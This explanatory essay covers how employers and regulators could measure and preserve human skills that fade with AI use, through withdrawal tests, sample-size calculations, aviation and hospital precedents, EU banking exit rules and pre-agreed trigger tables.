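David Martin of BCG has suggested that workers go a week without AI every quarter to prove that they can still do their jobs, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026). This would give them some practice but would measure their skill only if someone scored the work. A single average for the week would also hide any recovery during it, because a team that began badly and improved quickly could average the same as one that stayed mediocre.

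Withdrawing the AI shows how fast people recover when they have to practise, but not what they will do once it returns. In the models where people stay dependent because they keep choosing AI, a team could regain its skill during the test and then lose it again. The employer could check for this by making the AI optional after the test and recording how much work people still do without it.

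## How monitoring could be built while reversal is still practical

Withdrawal tests, drills and retraining take people away from their work, so an institution can realistically monitor only some of the tasks it hands to AI. It has to decide which tasks matter and measure how well its staff do them without AI while it still has time to rebuild the skills.

### Choosing which capabilities to keep

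Keeping people in practice is worth paying for if it costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose upkeep costs *U* a year, *p* is the chance in any year that the AI disappears for a long time, *h* is the harm done in each month that nobody can do the work, and *m* is the number of months by which upkeep shortens the rebuild time. Upkeep then pays for itself when

*U* < *p* × *h* × *m*

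For example, suppose a hospital laboratory can keep its technicians in practice for $200,000 a year. It has a 2% chance each year of losing its AI, and each month without test results would cost $1 million. Practised technicians could restore the manual service in three months, and unpractised ones in 24. Regular practice would therefore shorten an outage by 21 months, which is worth an average of $420,000 a year, so the laboratory should pay for it. If unpractised technicians needed only six months, the practice would be worth $60,000 a year, and the laboratory should let the skill lapse.

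The calculation assumes the AI remains unavailable until the laboratory has finished rebuilding. In an outage of a few days, the harm depends on fallback capacity instead. Some harms, such as deaths, are also hard to express in dollars. But even with rough guesses, one can distinguish a lifesaving skill that takes years to rebuild from one an employee could relearn in an afternoon.

People who check an AI's work need their skill every day, so the value of that skill shouldn't be judged by the chance of a long outage. A pharmacist who approves AI-drafted prescriptions, for example, uses her knowledge of doses on each one. If that knowledge fades, patients are at risk straight away, even if the AI never goes down.

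### The case for letting skills go

A manager could accept the formula and still decide that hardly any skill is worth keeping up. AI services are rarely down for long, and a firm whose supplier fails can often switch to another. If a second supplier cut the laboratory's yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%, upkeep would be worth only $105,000, about half its cost. Practice also reduces output every week. If AI lets a caseworker decide claims four times as fast, deciding a fifth of them by hand increases her total working time by 60%. Where AI does the job better than people, practice may also harm the clients whose cases she decides by hand.

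This argument is right for many tasks, but it depends on substitutes being available, and they may be harder to arrange than managers expect. ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the euro area's largest banks, reports that 82% of the critical functions they outsource to external companies would be difficult or impossible to move to another provider. Of those, 95% would be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. Together, these figures suggest that banks could not easily do either with about 78% of the critical functions they outsource. The figures cover all kinds of outsourcing, and an AI model may be easier to replace than a payment system.

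A record of short outages is weak evidence about long ones. A court order, a bankruptcy or the discovery of a serious flaw could make a model unavailable for months. Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted for weeks. Firms have little history from which to estimate how likely such events are.

Having caseworkers do one claim in 20 by hand, rather than one in five, would at least reduce the time practice adds to their work from 60% to 15%. However, nobody has established how little practice is enough, and in Park and colleagues' simulations even a 20% requirement left people with less than a third of full competence.

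### Designing the programme

Monitoring should start before an institution adopts AI. Without a baseline record of how staff perform unaided, the institution cannot tell whether those who later score poorly have lost a skill or never had it. The baseline should also record how many people can teach the skill and how much work the institution completes in a drill. An institution that already uses AI can no longer collect this baseline, but it can test a branch that has not adopted the system, or measure its staff now and watch for further decline.

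The later tests have to be as hard as the first. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, whose protocol concerns people who check factual claims with AI, warns that a difference in scores between two tests with different questions does not measure skill loss unless the tests are matched for difficulty. One solution is to write two matched sets of questions. Half the staff take set A before adoption and set B afterwards, and the other half take them in the opposite order.

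Once the AI is in use, a computer should choose at random which cases people handle without it, so that they cannot pick only the easy ones. The employer should also record every time someone switches the AI back on, so that refusals to work without it, like those of the developers in METR's study, are noticed.

Withholding AI to test doctors could harm patients if the AI catches things that the doctors miss. A radiologist can avoid this by recording her own reading of a scan before the AI shows its marks, then correcting her report if necessary. This gives her practice and lets the hospital score her unaided reading. The score is an imperfect measure of how she would do without the AI, because she may be less careful when she knows it will check her work.

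The employer also needs a group that keeps practising. It could randomly choose some teams to do a fixed share of their work without AI while the others use it as they like, then give both groups the same unaided test. If scores fell only among the teams without regular practice, that would point to disuse. The Polish colonoscopy researchers could not check this because they had no comparison group.

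Some people will leave before the last test. An employer that expects to lose a fifth of its participants and needs 100 at the end has to start with 125. Those who leave may also be the most or least skilled, so the employer should compare their earlier scores with those of the people who stay.

Each year, the employer should retrain a small random sample of staff, record how long they take to reach the old standard and test them again some months later. A skill that returns within a week and fades within a month will need continuing practice.

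Finally, the institution needs outage drills that measure throughput. Managers should switch off the AI on a random day, then count how many cases staff finish in an hour, how many contain errors and which resource runs out first. Short drills can mislead. British air traffic control had about four hours of stored flight data when its software failed in 2023, so a three-hour drill might have found nothing wrong.

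### How many cases a reliable answer takes

Detecting a modest loss of skill takes more cases than most employers would expect. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate has fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%, as it did in Poland. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the fall is real. With the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases it needs in each period is

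*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are now the two detection rates. This gives about 820 colonoscopies before the AI arrives and another 820 afterwards. The Polish researchers had 795 and 648, which gave them roughly a 75% chance of detecting a fall that large. To detect a fall half the size, a hospital would need about 3,400 in each period.

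A hospital could not judge an individual doctor quickly this way. The 19 Polish doctors did about 42 colonoscopies each in the three months before AI, and at that pace one doctor would need almost five years to do 820. Over 42 cases, a doctor whose true rate was 28.4% could easily record anything from 15% to 42%, so a hospital that disciplined doctors for one bad quarter would mostly be punishing them for chance variation.

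Even the figure of 820 is too low, because it treats every case as independent. A careful doctor is careful with all her patients, so 42 cases from one doctor carry less information than 42 cases from different doctors. Statisticians allow for this clustering by multiplying the sample by

1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

where *k* is the number of cases per doctor and *ρ* measures how alike those cases are. If *ρ* is 0.02, a hospital group with 42 cases per doctor needs about 1,500 in each period, from 36 doctors. A group with only 19 doctors would need about 315 cases from each, or 6,000 in all, so recruiting more doctors helps much more than waiting for more cases. The correction would be smaller if the same doctors took part in both periods, because lasting differences between them would partly cancel out.

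If doctors use AI for four cases in five, each supplies only about eight unaided cases a quarter, so the group needs nearly 120 doctors to produce a measurement every three months. Adding a practising group requires more cases because the researchers then have to compare two uncertain changes. Before allowing for clustering, they need about 1,700 cases per group in each period, or 6,800 in all, compared with 1,640 for a simple before-and-after test.

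Few hospitals have that many doctors, so most would have to pool their results. A small hospital that tests only its own staff learns little from finding no significant fall in skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* recommends choosing the smallest difference that matters in advance, and calling two results equivalent only if every plausible value for the difference between them is smaller than that. If a hospital cares about a loss of three points, and its results are consistent with anything from a five-point fall to a three-point rise, it still does not know whether its doctors have lost skill.

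### Precedents in aviation and hospitals

Regulators in several fields have already asked people to keep skills or backups that technology makes less necessary. Their experience is more useful as a guide to enforcing such rules than as proof that they work.

In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, encouraged them to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a report by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had never checked whether airlines did so. Of the nine randomly selected airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions, and one of those two restricted it to "low-threat" environments, where its managers said their pilots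 rarely or never flew.

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General also found weaknesses in the tests. A pilot who evaluates others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most switch on the autopilot as soon as they can, to avoid mistakes while being graded. The auditors recommended measures of how well pilots monitor the aircraft and standards for whether they get enough training in manual flying. The FAA rejected metrics as the basis for training. It pointed to a 2013 rule that required more manual flying in simulators, but did not explain how it knew this would be enough. The auditors left both recommendations open.

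The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the agency lists as active guidance, goes further by encouraging pilots to occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand. It also recommends that airlines test pilots with unexpected situations, because familiar exercises may not measure their underlying skill. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. That caution is reasonable, but an airline can count the hours without setting a quota, and it needs that count to know whether its pilots are practising. Because the guidance is voluntary, its existence doesn't show that pilots fly by hand more.

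Downtime drills in American hospitals, in which staff practise working without electronic records, are a more direct precedent. Federal safety guidance recommends an unannounced drill at least once a year. In 2018 Ethan Larsen and colleagues examined 76 reports of safety problems linked to failures of electronic record systems. Staff had not followed the downtime procedures, or had none to follow, in 46% of the reports, and had carried them out successfully in only 28%. Staff mostly file such reports when something goes wrong, so the figures probably make hospitals look less prepared than they are. Still, they suggest that a written procedure is a poor guide to what staff will do. A drill that ends once everyone has found the paper forms is also a poor guide, because it does not measure how many patients the staff could treat.

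### Exit plans for banks and videos for mathematicians

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA; European Union, 2022), which took effect in January 2025, requires financial firms to be able to leave a technology supplier without disrupting their business. Firms must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. If a critical supplier does not cooperate with EU supervisors, they can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

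Tuominen (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, writes in *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks* that some banks do not yet fully comply because they are behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for continuity. Tuominen says inspectors will check whether banks close these gaps. Meanwhile, the share of banks' technology budgets spent on cloud services rose from about 4% in 2021 to 17% in 2025.

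An exit plan can also succeed without preserving any human skill. A bank that moves its loan assessments from one AI supplier to another has met the aim of the rule, even if none of its staff could assess a loan. The most useful part of the law for monitoring skill loss is the requirement to test the plan. Supervisors could extend these tests to measure how much work staff can complete by hand.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has begun to test whether people understand work they may have done with AI. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, authors may use AI freely, but every paper needs a video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes with the author visible,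 and treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The organisers call these rules experiments, and it is too early to know their effect. They expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers under the new rules, which also limit each author to five, and perhaps many more without them. STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching every video would take roughly 690 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members, so the check is practical even at that scale.

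It is also easier to pass than a withdrawal test. Authors can rehearse, use AI to prepare their slides and avoid questions they cannot answer. Someone who explains a proof well might still be unable to find one unaided. But explaining a decision is close to the skill people need to supervise AI, and an employer could make the test harder by asking questions in person. For example, a benefits office could pick one AI-drafted decision a month from each caseworker and have a colleague ask the caseworker to defend it.

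### The Collingridge dilemma and triggers agreed in advance

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Skill loss fits this pattern well. In its first year of using AI, a hospital could easily protect manual practice but would have no evidence of a decline. Ten years later, it might have the evidence but no longer have staff who can teach the manual skills.

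The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described a similar "evidence dilemma" in its first edition in January 2025. Governments that act early may adopt unnecessary measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late. The report discussed several possible responses, including early warning systems that trigger particular measures when new evidence of a risk appears.

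An institution can use the same approach by agreeing now what it will do if a measure crosses a set level. It does not have to predict whether skill will fade. The agreement is also easier to reach early, before anyone knows whose budget will suffer. A hospital group with about 120 doctors might adopt this rule:

| Finding | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Unaided detection is at least four points below the baseline in one quarter | Check workloads, inspection times and the mix of patients |
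| It is at least four points below the baseline for two quarters in a row | Double the share of unaided work, then retrain a random sample of doctors and time them |
| The estimated rebuild time exceeds half of the time the group could wait | Halt staff cuts that rely on AI, and release money reserved for retraining |

If each reading, including the baseline, carries as much information as 820 independent cases, chance alone would produce a bad reading in about 4% of quarters. That would cause several false alarms in 25 years, so the first response should take few resources. The probability that any two given consecutive quarters would both be bad is less than 1% if detection hasn't changed, and about 73% if it has fallen by six points. The last trigger is set at half of the available time because confirming a decline and hiring teachers will take some of the rest.

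The trigger levels in the table are examples, and a real group would have to choose its own with little evidence. It should review them only on fixed dates, because managers who can revise a trigger after it has gone off will be tempted to loosen it. Rules can also fail because people ignore them, as many US Navy crews seem to have done with their daily celestial navigation exercise. A trigger is more likely to work if a named person must act on it, and if the response goes ahead unless the board publicly votes to stop it.

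### Who would run it, pay for it or hide the results

Employers have to collect the data, because they control the work and can switch off the AI, but they are badly placed to judge the results. A hospital whose doctors do poorly without AI could face lawsuits, and a firm that has cut staff to pay for AI has little incentive to find out that it can no longer manage without it. AI suppliers may not want customers to practise working without their products. Workers could lose their licences or jobs over a low score. Training companies and consultants have the opposite incentive, because they can profit from alarming results.

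An outside body could reduce these problems by collecting the scores from many employers and publishing only pooled results. Medical colleges and other professional associations already set exams and know what good unaided work looks like, although they also have members to protect. People would have less reason to cheat or refuse if their results could not be used to take away their licences. A separate auditor should check whether the regulator is doing its job, as the inspector general did with the FAA.

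Left to themselves, employers will probably spend too little on keeping staff in practice. In Battu's model, organisations use more AI than is best for society if they ignore part of the value of people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. As with training beginners, a firm that keeps its staff in practice pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals, and here the public benefits too. This supports shared funding, such as a levy on all the employers in a profession, or public money where lives depend on the skill. The argument does not justify preserving every skill, and Battu's figures are illustrative, so they cannot be used to set the size of a levy.

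### What official bodies propose

Official proposals mostly cover parts of the problem. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, discusses the weakening of people's skills among the risks to human autonomy, but it assesses evidence and does not recommend particular policies. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. It does not require anyone to test that competence with the AI switched off.

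Central banks have gone further in planning for a long loss of technology. *Ensuring critical financial functions for society amid evolving cyber risks* (Storgaard, 2026) describes recommendations Denmark's central bank made after studying what would happen if a major bank or shared system failed for a long time. Banks would keep copies of essential deposit data in a secure vault and build emergency platforms so that people could still use payment cards, receive their salaries and transfer money. The plan is not meant to keep every bank's full range of services running.

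Other institutions could limit upkeep in the same way. A benefits office might decide that, without AI, it must still handle emergency payments within two days, but that everything else can wait. If those payments are a tenth of its claims, it needs a fallback capacity of 10% and enough practised caseworkers to supply it, rather than a whole office ready to work by hand.
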